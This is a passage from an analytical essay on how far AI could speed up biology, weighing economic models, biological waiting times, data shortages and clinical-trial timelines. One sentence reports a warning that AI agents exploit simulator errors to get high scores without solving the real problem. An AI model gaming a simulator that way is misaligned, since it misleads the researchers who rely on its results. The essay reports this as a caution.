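In Jones's model, laboratories can move money from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still expensive. About two-thirds of research spending goes on people and a third on equipment, materials and buildings. Even an infinitely productive AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers now do to speed up progress tenfold. If it took over 80%, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines for the same speed-up. If it took over only a quarter, progress could speed up at most fourfold.

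Amodei's powerful AI would do nearly everything that biologists do, but these figures also assume that microscopes, sequencers and the rest of the laboratory improve as much as the AI does. Jones notes that large gains are harder to reach if they don't. His formula also covers the extreme case in which AI does all the human work perfectly and for free while equipment and materials stay exactly as they are, though he does not work it out. The speed-up is then 1 divided by the square of the share of present spending that goes on equipment and materials. That share is a third, so research would go nine times as fast. The saved salaries would pay for three times as many experiments, and each would contribute three times as much because thinking was no longer scarce. If people still did a tenth of their present work, the speed-up would be about sixfold.

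Ninefold is close to Amodei's prediction of "at least" tenfold, but it is the most that AI could achieve in this model, not a minimum. The model also measures only how much research a budget buys, and more money doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from almost the same fact, that labour makes up about 70% of research costs, but assumes an elasticity of 1. This removes the ceiling, and 27 times as much thinking is enough for a tenfold speed-up, before allowing for duplicated work and ideas becoming harder to find. A tenfold speed-up is therefore fairly easy under this assumption but not quite possible under the other, and there seems to be no direct measurement for biology that would show which is right.

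The answer is unclear even for AI research, which leaves much better records. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in that field. In one of their models the two were strong substitutes. In another the elasticity of substitution was about zero, meaning that one could hardly replace the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests the inexpensive alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Someone could ask the heads of biology laboratories the same thing about staff and experiments.

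The ceiling in Jones's model would rise if AI also made experiments cheaper or more informative. Amodei expects it to, because he thinks intelligence will find ways around the other limits. In a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty agrees that better tools would speed up biology but thinks many of them have to be developed first. Without faster experiments and better measurements, he argues, AI may not have the data it needs to reach its full potential. For example, biologists still have to test in the laboratory whether a gene from a common plant will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe.

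## Experiments that cannot be hurried

Biologists spend much of their time waiting for things to grow. McCarty writes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under ideal conditions, while human cells divide about once a day. Turning one cell into a million takes 20 doublings, so bacteria need a little under seven hours and human cells almost three weeks. An AI that understood cells perfectly would have to wait just as long for them to grow, but it could choose a faster organism or find a way to do the experiment without growing anything.

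### Biology or method

Almost every experiment in molecular biology involves cloning DNA. Researchers copy the piece they want, paste it into a loop of DNA and put the loop into bacteria, which copy it again as they multiply. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole job takes up to a week. McCarty estimates that faster-growing bacteria, or a method that needs no bacteria, would save a day or two.

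Animal experiments take longer. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the pups need another six to eight weeks before they can breed, so a strain that requires two rounds of breeding takes about five months. Studying old age in mice means waiting roughly two years. Malina writes in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* that even without breeding or ageing, a full cycle of a mouse experiment is nearly impossible to finish in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. Malina leads machine-learning engineering at a gene-therapy company and thinks biologists tolerate far too much delay.

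The longest waits involve patients. Finding out whether a cancer treatment keeps people alive for five years means following them for five years. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in AI agents, write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time." They point out that treatments for cancer, chronic conditions and degenerative brain diseases all need years of monitoring. Plant breeders also have to wait, because a test of drought resistance takes at least one growing season and has to be run in several climates.

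| Wait | Usual length | What biology fixes | What a better method could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing bacteria for cloning | A day or two | How fast the cells divide | Use a faster species, or copy the DNA without cells |
| Growing human cells | Days to weeks | About one division a day | Start with more cells, or test smaller samples |
| Growing tissue from stem cells | Weeks to months | The pace of development | Keep grown tissue in stock |
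| Breeding mice | About ten weeks per generation | Pregnancy and growth | Edit embryos directly instead of crossing strains |
| Ageing mice | About two years | The pace of ageing | Keep old mice in stock, or measure ageing earlier |
| Following patients | Months to decades | How soon the disease or the drug shows its effect | Find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome |

Few of the improvements in the last column speed up the biology. Some move the wait to before the project begins. A laboratory that keeps old mice can immediately test a drug meant for old age, but it can't use them to test a drug that has to be started in youth. Other improvements replace the outcome with something researchers can measure sooner, which helps only if the early measurement predicts the outcome well.

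### A formula for the limit

In August 2025, Hebenstreit and colleagues proposed a simple way to calculate how much these waits matter:

**total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time**

Compressible time is the part of a project that AI or robots could do faster. The acceleration factor is a task's old duration divided by its new one. Non-compressible time stays the same however capable the AI is. MedUni Vienna's study summary, *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), gives cell division, the development of an organism and the course of a disease as examples.

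The team applied the formula to an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate. Researchers spend 24 of those months reading, planning, analysing and writing, and 12 on laboratory work, including three months of pure waiting. The team assumed that a very advanced future AI would make the thinking 100 times faster and the laboratory work that can be sped up 25 times faster.

If only the thinking speeds up, the project takes 24 ÷ 100 + 12, or 12.2 months, about three times as fast. If the laboratory work speeds up too, it takes 24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3, or 3.6 months, ten times as fast. Waiting then makes up five-sixths of the project, up from a twelfth originally.

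This matches the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicts, but the match depends on three months of waiting, a figure the team assumed rather than measured. With six months of waiting, the same AI would finish in about six and a half months, and the speed-up would be less than sixfold.

A drug programme involves far more waiting. Suppose one takes 120 months, about the current time from the first animal tests to approval, and 72 of those months are fixed because animals and patients need time to respond. The 72 is only illustrative, as a vaccine against a common infection might need less time and a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would need more.

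| Speed-up of all compressible work | 36-month project, 3 months fixed | 120-month programme, 72 months fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 120 months |
| 2 times | 19.5 months (1.8 times as fast) | 96 months (1.25 times as fast) |
| 10 times | 6.3 months (5.7 times) | 76.8 months (1.6 times) |
| 100 times | 3.3 months (10.8 times) | 72.5 months (1.7 times) |
| Unlimited | 3 months (12 times) | 72 months (1.7 times) |

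However good the AI, the long programme can go at most about 1.7 times as fast while the 72 fixed months remain. Having AI speed up the rest of the work 100 times instead of 10 saves a little over four months, less than the seven saved by cutting the fixed time by a tenth. For the whole programme to go ten times as fast, the fixed part would have to shrink to less than 12 months, so anyone who expects a tenfold speed-up in medicine has to explain how that would happen.

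### Where the factors come from

The acceleration factors of 100 and 25 come from published reports. Hebenstreit and colleagues found 20 usable values in 16 publications, eight for thinking and 12 for laboratory work. Five of the eight values for thinking are between 1.3 and 3, and three of these come from consulting, office writing and programming, not from science. The remaining three values are between 130 and 225 and come from AI systems that carried out a whole task by themselves. One system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in about eight minutes each.

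The comparison figure for those articles, 10 to 40 hours, comes from Wikipedia editors' reports about their own work rather than from timing people as they wrote the same articles. Hebenstreit and colleagues also warn that nobody can judge such gains without counting the time spent checking the results. Still, later systems make a very large speed-up of reading and analysis seem realistic. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two of them, Co-Scientist and Robin, which did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months.

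The evidence for laboratory work is weaker. Three of the 12 values come from a single protein-engineering project, because Hebenstreit and colleagues counted the actual result and two hypothetical scenarios separately. The project took six months with robots, including shipping delays, compared with an estimated 6 to 12 months without them, so the robots at most doubled its speed. The engineers thought better planning could cut the six months to two, and running without a break could cut them to a week or two. Two more values are a company's claims about its own service, and the highest, 100, is an anecdote from one doctoral student. A factor of 25 is a fair guess at how much robots can speed up a task that suits them, but there is little evidence that they could speed up a whole laboratory that much.

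The team also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led studies published in prominent journals. Each described how long one of their projects had taken and judged whether the two factors would have been realistic for it. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought a factor of 100 was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about coming up with hypotheses, and seven thought 25 was too high for laboratory work. They were more hopeful about preparing a manuscript, for which four found a factor of 100 plausible and two thought it too low.

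The researchers then rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. The only one that all eight considered at least moderate was the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools. Six rated biological time at least a moderate limit, and three of those six called it crucial. One explained that taking blood from 200 people can't be hurried, and another had needed to measure an effect three months after treatment. But one of the eight rated biological time an insignificant limit.

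Eight people are too few to represent biomedical research, and they had seen the published speed-ups before they answered, which may have swayed them. One expected to be wrong about most of the predictions. Their accounts of past projects are probably more reliable. The projects lasted 36 to 118 months, with an average of 72. On average, laboratory work took 20 months and getting the paper published took 14.

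The team's formula treats publication as thinking that could go 100 times faster, but most of those 14 months were probably spent waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks and another in which each reviewer worked for about six hours per round. If AI made the researchers' own thinking 100 times faster but left laboratory work, publication and ethics approval as they are, the average project in the survey would shrink from 72 months to about 36. A cleverer AI in the laboratory would not remove the wait for publication, even though that wait has nothing to do with biology. Journals could speed up their part if they wanted to, and researchers can already post their results before review.

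### Speed and throughput

Reports about fast laboratories often confuse speed, which is how soon a given result arrives, with throughput, which is how many results arrive in a year. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, a robot chemist did 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, or 344 days in all, so the robot's throughput was about 40 times as high. But the robot worked in batches of 16 and finished one about every four and a half hours, which is roughly half a working day. Any single result therefore came hardly any sooner than it would have from a person, and the gain came from running many samples at once, day and night.

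Similarly, a company that runs experiments for remote customers claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, which is 90 times as fast. Its customers publish only twice as fast, in one year instead of almost two.

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a twentieth of a job's time goes to steps that must follow one another (its serial time), even an unlimited number of processors can make the job at most 20 times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tests the law on teams of AI agents. When most steps of a task depended on earlier ones, adding agents brought almost no improvement. Even on tasks that the agents could easily divide up, the gains were well below the maximum the law allows. The agents worked entirely on computers and did not have to wait for cells or animals.

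In medicine, the serial steps can be whole generations of treatment. Getting from early research to an approved drug now takes about 12 years, so about eight generations fit into a century if each builds on what doctors learned from the last. Fitting eight generations into ten years would leave 15 months for each, including design, animal tests, treatment of patients and follow-up, and phase 2 trials alone now take longer than that. A thousand laboratories working in parallel could produce a thousand first-generation treatments in those 15 months, but no second-generation ones, because no patients would have taken the first generation long enough for doctors to learn from the results.

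This calculation is too strict in some ways. Researchers don't have to wait for a drug's approval before they start on its successor, and the first few patients often show them what to change. Some experiments are run one after another only because money is short. A team testing ten compounds in sequence could test them all at once with ten times the budget. A better planner would also learn more from each experiment and so need fewer.

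*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to Amodei's forecast and argues that the predicted progress would take 5 to 10 years, rather than 5 to 10 months, because it requires a chain of insights that depend on one another. The serial part in Liang's model is human judgement, because people tell the AI what they want and check its work. The model does not cover an AI that sets its own goals. Amodei imagines AI that needs far less direction, so he could reject this part of the argument. Liang treats the wait for physical processes as an additional limit, which would still apply.

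### Quicker methods

Hebenstreit and colleagues chose to consider only biologists' current research methods. McCarty is more interested in changing them. Most of his proposals would make experiments quicker or cheaper, and he thinks even a 10% improvement in a common technique would save millions of hours a year.

One proposal is to make bacteria grow faster by shrinking their genome, so that it takes less time to copy, or by selecting the fastest growers over many generations. Biologists could also switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. It could turn one cell into a million in about three hours, compared with seven for *E. coli*. The faster growth would help more in a lab where robots work through the night than in one where researchers leave the bacteria to grow overnight anyway.

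Leaving out the bacteria saves more time. ISAAA's *Stanford University Bioengineers Speed Up Protein Testing to 24 Hours* (2026) describes a method called MIDAS, in which researchers assemble genes in a test tube and put them straight into mammalian cells. They can design, make and test variants of a protein within a day, instead of the usual days or weeks. This is the best evidence for McCarty's view, because it means that much of the usual delay came from the method rather than from the proteins or the cells. However, the method speeds up only tests in cells, and finding out what the protein does in an animal takes as long as before.

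McCarty would also like DNA to be 100 times cheaper. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. The gene for a protein with 1,000 building blocks has 3,000 letters, so it costs about $300. Cheaper DNA would mainly let teams run more experiments. It would speed up research only where testing many designs at once reduced the number of rounds of experiments needed.

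He is more doubtful about automation, at least in the short term, because even common experiments often fail for obscure reasons. He quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect AI to be better at spotting such problems than older laboratory robots, which follow a fixed script and leave the troubleshooting to people.

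There is some early evidence that the forecasts are right. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Together they ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and made a protein about 40% cheaper to produce. But all the results were for a single protein, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*.

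OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* gives the clearest sign so far that AI can improve laboratory methods, as Amodei expects it to. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard cloning procedure, making it 79 times as efficient. Efficiency here means the number of correct copies researchers get from the same amount of DNA, so the gain saves time only when a low yield would have forced them to start again.

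In a December 2025 newsletter post, McCarty agreed with critics that a person could have done this work, but he still liked it because he thinks researchers should put more effort into improving mundane methods. He also pointed out that the procedure is an easy test for AI because it needs only three enzymes and has few variables.

People have improved such methods without AI too. Malina mentions that one-step cloning has replaced multi-step procedures over the past 15 years, and that the company Plasmidsaurus now sequences small loops of DNA overnight for $15. Engineers have also automated directed evolution, in which researchers repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the best versions, so AI will probably find further shortcuts. But nearly all the shortcuts so far are for work with molecules and single cells, where the waits were already short. Nobody has found a comparable way to speed up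 studies that must wait for a mouse to age or a slow cancer to progress.

### Fewer experiments

AI could also save time by making some experiments unnecessary, most simply through better planning. One researcher in the Vienna survey had spent 12 months in the laboratory trying to optimise the wrong thing. Under the formula, much of that year would count as laboratory work that robots could speed up, but a good adviser might have prevented it. The researcher was not sure that a human-level AI would have noticed the mistake, and feared that a robotic laboratory running around the clock would waste money even faster.

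The blogger qbilius, in *Research planner for biology*, thinks that poor planning and troubleshooting hold up experiments more than manual work does. Faster robots don't help much if the experiment has a serious flaw. If this is right, AI could help more, because planning is a form of thinking. But troubleshooting also involves experiments. When a cell culture fails to grow, Malina writes, researchers often need several rounds of tests to find out why, and each round takes days and may rule out only one cause.

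Bad advice can also waste more time than good advice saves. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of why laboratory and field scientists hesitate to use AI, quotes a researcher who operates on the brains of trained rats. An operation can take eight hours or more, and one mistake could kill an animal that took months to train. Suppose AI advice saves an hour per operation, and replacing a dead rat takes 500 hours of work. The advice would save time overall only if it caused fewer than one extra death in 500 operations. Scientists whose material takes a long time to replace have good reason to adopt AI more cautiously than programmers, who can usually undo a mistake in seconds.

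Simulation could save more time than planning because it could replace the experiment itself. AlphaFold's predictions have already made it unnecessary to work out the structures of some proteins in the laboratory. Malina would next like a program that predicts whether a given cell will produce a given protein, which now takes weeks of laboratory work to find out. Researchers are still collecting the measurements needed to build a general version.

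The long-term goal is a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for biologists to experiment on it instead of on living cells. McCarty hopes to see one in his lifetime, but he thinks building it will take a great many real experiments. In one of his examples, scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice. About 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the other 60% survived and looked entirely normal. A useful simulation would have to predict both outcomes from the same deletion. *Research planner for biology* also describes whole-cell simulation as a distant prospect.

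Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to decide which experiments are worth doing, not to replace them. They warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting errors in a simulator, so that a design gets a high score without solving the real problem. A good simulation could still shorten the wait considerably. If a project needs five two-month rounds of mouse experiments and simulation makes three of them unnecessary, the waiting falls from ten months to four.

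The longest experiments are much harder to replace with simulations. Before researchers could trust a simulation of patients' health five years after treatment, they would first have to compare its predictions with data from real patients followed for five years. Records of old trials can supply some of this data, but not for untried kinds of treatment.

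## The data that biology lacks

An AI system can replace an experiment only if it has learned from enough earlier ones. AlphaFold can predict protein structures because biologists spent half a century working them out in the laboratory and storing them in one public archive. No comparable archive records how cells, tissues and patients respond to treatment.

### Why AlphaFold was a favourable case

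AlphaFold has one well-defined task, which is to predict the position of each atom in a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the protein's building blocks. Biologists had good reason to think that the sequence contains the information needed. Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972, when he accepted the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure.

They also had data from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. It has had a standard file format since 1976, and *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* describes how journals and funders came to require researchers to deposit their data. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that solving a single structure takes months or years, and that biologists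 had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins. Some proteins appear in the archive more than once, so DeepMind had about 170,000 structures to train on, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

*PDBe and PDBe‐KB* estimates that repeating all the laboratory work behind the archive would cost around $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure. That expensive work was finished before DeepMind started, and training AlphaFold took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips.

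Success was also easy to check. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted the structures of proteins that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The organisers then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

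AlphaFold still does worst where data are scarce. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* gives two examples: orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and antibodies, which vary widely.

The computational biologist Claus Wilke thinks such successes give a misleading picture of the field. In a blog post that Dattani and Trefethen discuss, "We still can't predict much of anything in biology", he argues that researchers have applied AI mainly to problems where they had plenty of data and a good chance of success, such as those involving proteins that dissolve in water. He remembers papers from the 2000s that gave the impression that protein design, the docking of one protein onto another and enzyme design were all solved. Twenty years later, people are still working on all three, and the available methods often do poorly on the particular protein a biologist needs.

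In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan defends the newer tools. He works at Noetik, a company that uses AI to develop cancer treatments. His example is BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. The best earlier method was to generate hundreds of thousands of random protein fragments and check each one with AlphaFold. Mahajan calls BindCraft transformative for targets that biologists have studied well, but he agrees with Wilke that it may fail on proteins nobody has characterised in the laboratory.

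### What is missing

Most data about cells come from observation. Researchers record which genes are active in a healthy cell and in a diseased one, but a gene that is active only in diseased cells might be causing the disease, reacting to it or fighting it. To find out whether blocking the gene would help, researchers have to block it. The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 reports that data from such interventions are scarce and scattered across databases with no common standard (*AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸*, 2026).

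Nobody could collect all the data that biology lacks. Kimmel (2026) points out in *The new era of predictive biology* that testing every pair of genes in one simple type of cell would take about 100 million experiments. Testing every possible 100-letter DNA switch that turns up a gene's activity would take about 10<sup>60</sup>.

Measurements over time are also rare. The usual way to measure a cell's gene activity destroys the cell, so researchers see each cell only once and have to guess how it changes. Cheaper methods can avoid this. The drug company Recursion used to stain its cells with dyes, which usually meant killing them first. Mahajan says it dropped the dyes because its AI models did just as well with plain microscope images, and it can now watch the same living cells for weeks.

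Laboratories also run experiments differently. Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug-discovery company Insitro, warns in a passage quoted by Markov Bio that a model trained on pooled data from separate experiments will pick up differences that have nothing to do with biology. If one laboratory supplied most of the diseased cells and another most of the healthy ones, a model could score well just by recognising the laboratory. Comparable measurements of protein function are scarce. Asimov Press counts roughly a dozen datasets of more than 5,000 measurements that link a protein's sequence to its function. The function measured can differ between datasets, from binding another protein to cutting it, and even combined, the datasets are too small for a rough predictive model.

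Many published results may also be wrong. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical findings from prominent journals. Even if the true share were half that, an AI trained on the whole literature would have learned many false claims.

The literature also contains too few failed experiments. AlphaFold did not need any, but a model that predicts which drugs work needs to be trained on many that don't, and researchers seldom publish those results. Kimmel's remedy is to test thousands of random DNA sequences, most of which will probably do nothing, and train a model on all the results.

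Most drug candidates fail in human trials, so the industry has a huge supply of failures to study. But Mahajan says that companies usually measure only one or two things in the tissue they take from trial patients. They may then throw the samples away or store them where outsiders can hardly get at them, and they are reluctant to share. One company, Artera AI, did obtain samples from old Phase 3 prostate cancer trials and used them to build an FDA-approved test that predicts which patients will respond to a hormone-blocking treatment. Researchers could get this kind of data without new experiments or waiting if the owners agreed to share it.

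Data from patients are the hardest to get. Dattani notes that about 5% of people have some rare disease, but a typical one affects only about 20 people in 100,000, so there are few patients to learn from. Popular genetic tests read only a small part of the genome and miss most of the unusual mutations that cause such diseases. Mahajan would most like maps of tumours that show where each of about 20,000 proteins is, but thinks it would cost far too much to make enough of them to be useful.

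### How much a better test is worth

Until better patient data exist, drug developers have to rely on cells, animals and computer models, whose usefulness depends on their predictive validity. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine how much predictive validity matters. In the model, every drug candidate has two scores, one from a laboratory test and one for how well it would work in patients. Developers see only the laboratory score and advance the candidates that score above a threshold.

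The model has three inputs. The first is the correlation between the two scores, which Scannell and Bosley use as their measure of predictive validity. It is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The second is how many candidates developers test for each one they take forward, and the third is how rare good candidates are. If both scores follow a bell curve, these inputs determine what share of the chosen candidates will work in patients.

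Suppose one candidate in 100 would work. The model then gives these success rates:

| Correlation between test and patients | Take the best 1 in 100 | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |

If a test's results have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, a company that picks the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates succeeds 14% of the time. Testing 10,000 candidates raises this to 21%, while raising the correlation to 0.5 and still testing 1,000 raises it to 23%. If the test is nearly useless, even testing a hundred times as many candidates barely improves the success rate.

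Testing more candidates sometimes helps more than the better correlation does. A company that now picks the best of 100 candidates, for example, gains slightly more from testing ten times as many. Scannell and Bosley claim only that the better correlation helps more over much of the range they examined. They find that when good candidates are rare, a gain of 0.1 in correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number tested. They add that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small, or would have no way to detect it.

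Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In an example where one candidate in ten would work, a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients finds a good candidate for every 14 screened, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. Adding a test can lower the success rate if its results closely match those of the first test but correlate weakly with results in patients. An AI model trained on mouse experiments could have this flaw, because its predictions would match the mouse results and developers might mistake the match for independent evidence.

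The main difficulty is that nobody can measure these correlations precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people. Scannell and Bosley say any estimate is at best an educated guess. They suggest running collections of known drugs through many laboratory tests, one disease area at a time, to see which tests would have predicted the results in patients. AI could help with the analysis, but the analysis would still require the patients' results.

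### Producing data on purpose

Several organisations have decided to produce the missing data themselves, mostly for cells. In June 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute released State, a model that predicts how a drug or genetic change affects a cell's gene activity. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), Arc trained it on data from 167 million cells that researchers had only observed and more than 100 million they had treated in some way, from 70 cell lines. Arc's collection has since grown to over 300 million cells.

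*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, describes a model trained on 564 million cell profiles. The data on interventions covered only 15,905 different ones, while there are 100 million possible pairs of genes. CellGemma captured 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response. The team then used it to search 15,000 compounds for any that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise and attack. In the laboratory, some of the compounds it picked increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines.

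Because of the model, the team did not have to test all 15,000 compounds, but the result is still only in cells. *The Landscape of Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Ding, 2026) describes predicting the effects of interventions as an open challenge for such models. In Arc's 2026 virtual cell contest, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

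The largest project is the Virtual Biology Initiative of Biohub, a non-profit research organisation backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) describes the $1.8 billion in commitments announced in October 2026. The US Department of Energy will spend more than $500 million over five years, and Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta will together contribute $300 million. The total seems to include more than $500 million that the government had already spent on existing datasets, so the new money is probably well below $1.8 billion. *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) reports that companies that help produce data can keep the data private for a year.

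Alex Rives, Biohub's chief scientist, thinks accurate models may need data from billions or even trillions of cells, compared with hundreds of millions now. Biohub hopes to have its first large new datasets in about a year and accurate models within five years, by late 2031. If researchers then used such a model to find a drug, and the drug took the usual ten years to go from animal tests to approval, patients would get it around 2041.

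Other projects are smaller or more specialised. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation committed over $125 million to public biomedical data for AI. The equipment maker Danaher plans to open an autonomous laboratory in early 2027. Danaher says the laboratory could find antibodies and similar molecules up to eight times as fast as usual, but has not yet shown this.

Researchers are also collecting more data from people. *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that instruments can now measure thousands of proteins in human blood. UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers, began a project in January 2025 to measure up to 5,400 proteins in each of 600,000 samples. These include second samples that 100,000 of the volunteers gave years after their first. The project will therefore supply data on changes over time and links to later illness, two of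 the kinds that are missing. But it only observes people, so it can't show what would happen if a drug changed one of those proteins.

### Whether better models need less data

AlphaFold's victory in the 2020 contest supports both sides of the argument about data. Every team could use the same public archive, but AlphaFold's typical error was about a third of the next best team's, so the difference must have come largely from the model. Jumper and colleagues also had AlphaFold predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident about, and trained a new version on these together with the real structures. The new version was considerably more accurate. A good model evidently still needs an existing archive, but it can get much more out of it than a mediocre model can.

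Optimists think the same will happen in the rest of biology, without anyone having to understand how cells work. Albergotti expects future treatments to come from "simple pattern recognition of new biological information at scale". Kimmel argues that being able to predict what a system will do counts as understanding it. Markov Bio makes the case at greatest length in a 2022 essay. Researchers in language and games spent decades building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods with more data and computing power then beat those programs. Biology may be too complicated for any theory a person could understand, so Markov Bio recommends giving large neural networks every kind of biological data and letting them find the patterns.

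This answers part of Wilke's objection, since people's failure to understand biology doesn't prove that a machine can't predict it, but it doesn't answer the part about data. Language models learned from existing text, whereas researchers have to produce most biological data by experiment. Markov Bio accepts this and concludes that the main obstacle is the shortage of good stand-ins for the human body. In one of its examples, a model would need about a billion units of mouse data to learn as much as it could from a million units of human data. The company acknowledges that the formula behind this example may not apply. It proposes growing more realistic human tissue in the laboratory, which is close to what Scannell and Bosley recommend.

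AI could also reduce the amount of data needed by choosing the experiments. In active learning, a model selects the experiments predicted to be most informative, is updated with the results and selects again. Suppose this takes 200 experiments in ten rounds of 20, where a team without it would have run 1,000 all at once. That is four-fifths fewer experiments, but each round has to wait for the results of the one before. The series takes ten weeks if each round is a one-week test in cells, but twenty years if each round follows patients for two years. Running all 1,000 patient experiments at once would take only two years.

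## Why clinical trials take years, and what could shorten them

A trial that follows each patient for two years usually lasts about four. Before the first patient can take the drug, the company has to sign contracts with hospitals and get permission from ethics boards, and it then needs more than a year to find enough patients. AI could speed up some of this work but not the course of the disease, so how much it could shorten a trial depends on how much of the time goes to setup and recruitment rather than to following patients.

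### Where the time goes

The average Phase 3 trial took almost four years from final plan to closed database, according to figures for 2021–24 from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. It took 207.5 days to get from the final plan to the first patient's first visit, another 1,112.5 days to reach the last patient's last visit, and 61.5 more to close the database. The figures appear in CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), a set of slides from a partnership that the FDA and Duke University founded.

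The long middle part includes recruitment and treatment. Recruitment now takes about 16 months and has lengthened recently mainly because of the large number of cancer trials, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). That leaves very roughly 20 months between the last patient's enrolment and the last visit, though Tufts and IQVIA studied different sets of trials.

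On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its application for a drug's first trial in people, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan to speed up early trials.

| Step | Typical duration | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application for a first trial | About a year | Mostly administrative, with some manufacturing and animal tests |
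| FDA review of the trial plan | 30 days | Administrative |
| Ethics review, contracts and site set-up | About 7 months in Phase 3 | Administrative |
| Recruitment | About 16 months | Both: how many people have the disease, and how well hospitals find them |
| Treatment and follow-up of the last patients | About 20 months in Phase 3 | Mostly biological |
| Checking the data and closing the database | About 2 months | Administrative |
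| FDA review of the results | About 10 months | Administrative |

It takes about 55 months to get from the final plan of a Phase 3 trial to the FDA's decision. Treatment and follow-up take 20 of those months, so even if everything else were instant, the process would be a little less than three times as fast.

Much of the administrative delay is avoidable. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* examined nine large heart trials that started between 2004 and 2012. The median hospital took 255 days to get started and the fastest tenth took 106, even though hospitals in the same trial were testing the same drug under the same plan. Signing the contract alone took a median of 143 days.

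Companies have also made trials more complicated. Between 2015 and 2025, the average number of procedures in a large Phase 3 trial rose from 187 to 301 and the number of sites from 65 to 106, while the number of patients rose by less than a quarter, from 597 to 737. In 2018–21, 82% of Phase 3 trials needed at least one substantial change to their plans. Getting all the approvals for such a change takes 260 days on average, though the trial can often continue in the meantime. HHS cites a finding that 45% of changes were at least partly avoidable, so an AI that helped companies write better plans could save time.

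### Whether weak drugs are to blame

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks they are slow mainly because they have to evaluate "drugs that barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. Researchers need a huge trial to detect such a small benefit, whereas they could recognise a cure after treating a few people.

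The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a trial compares the share of patients who recover in two groups of equal size. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

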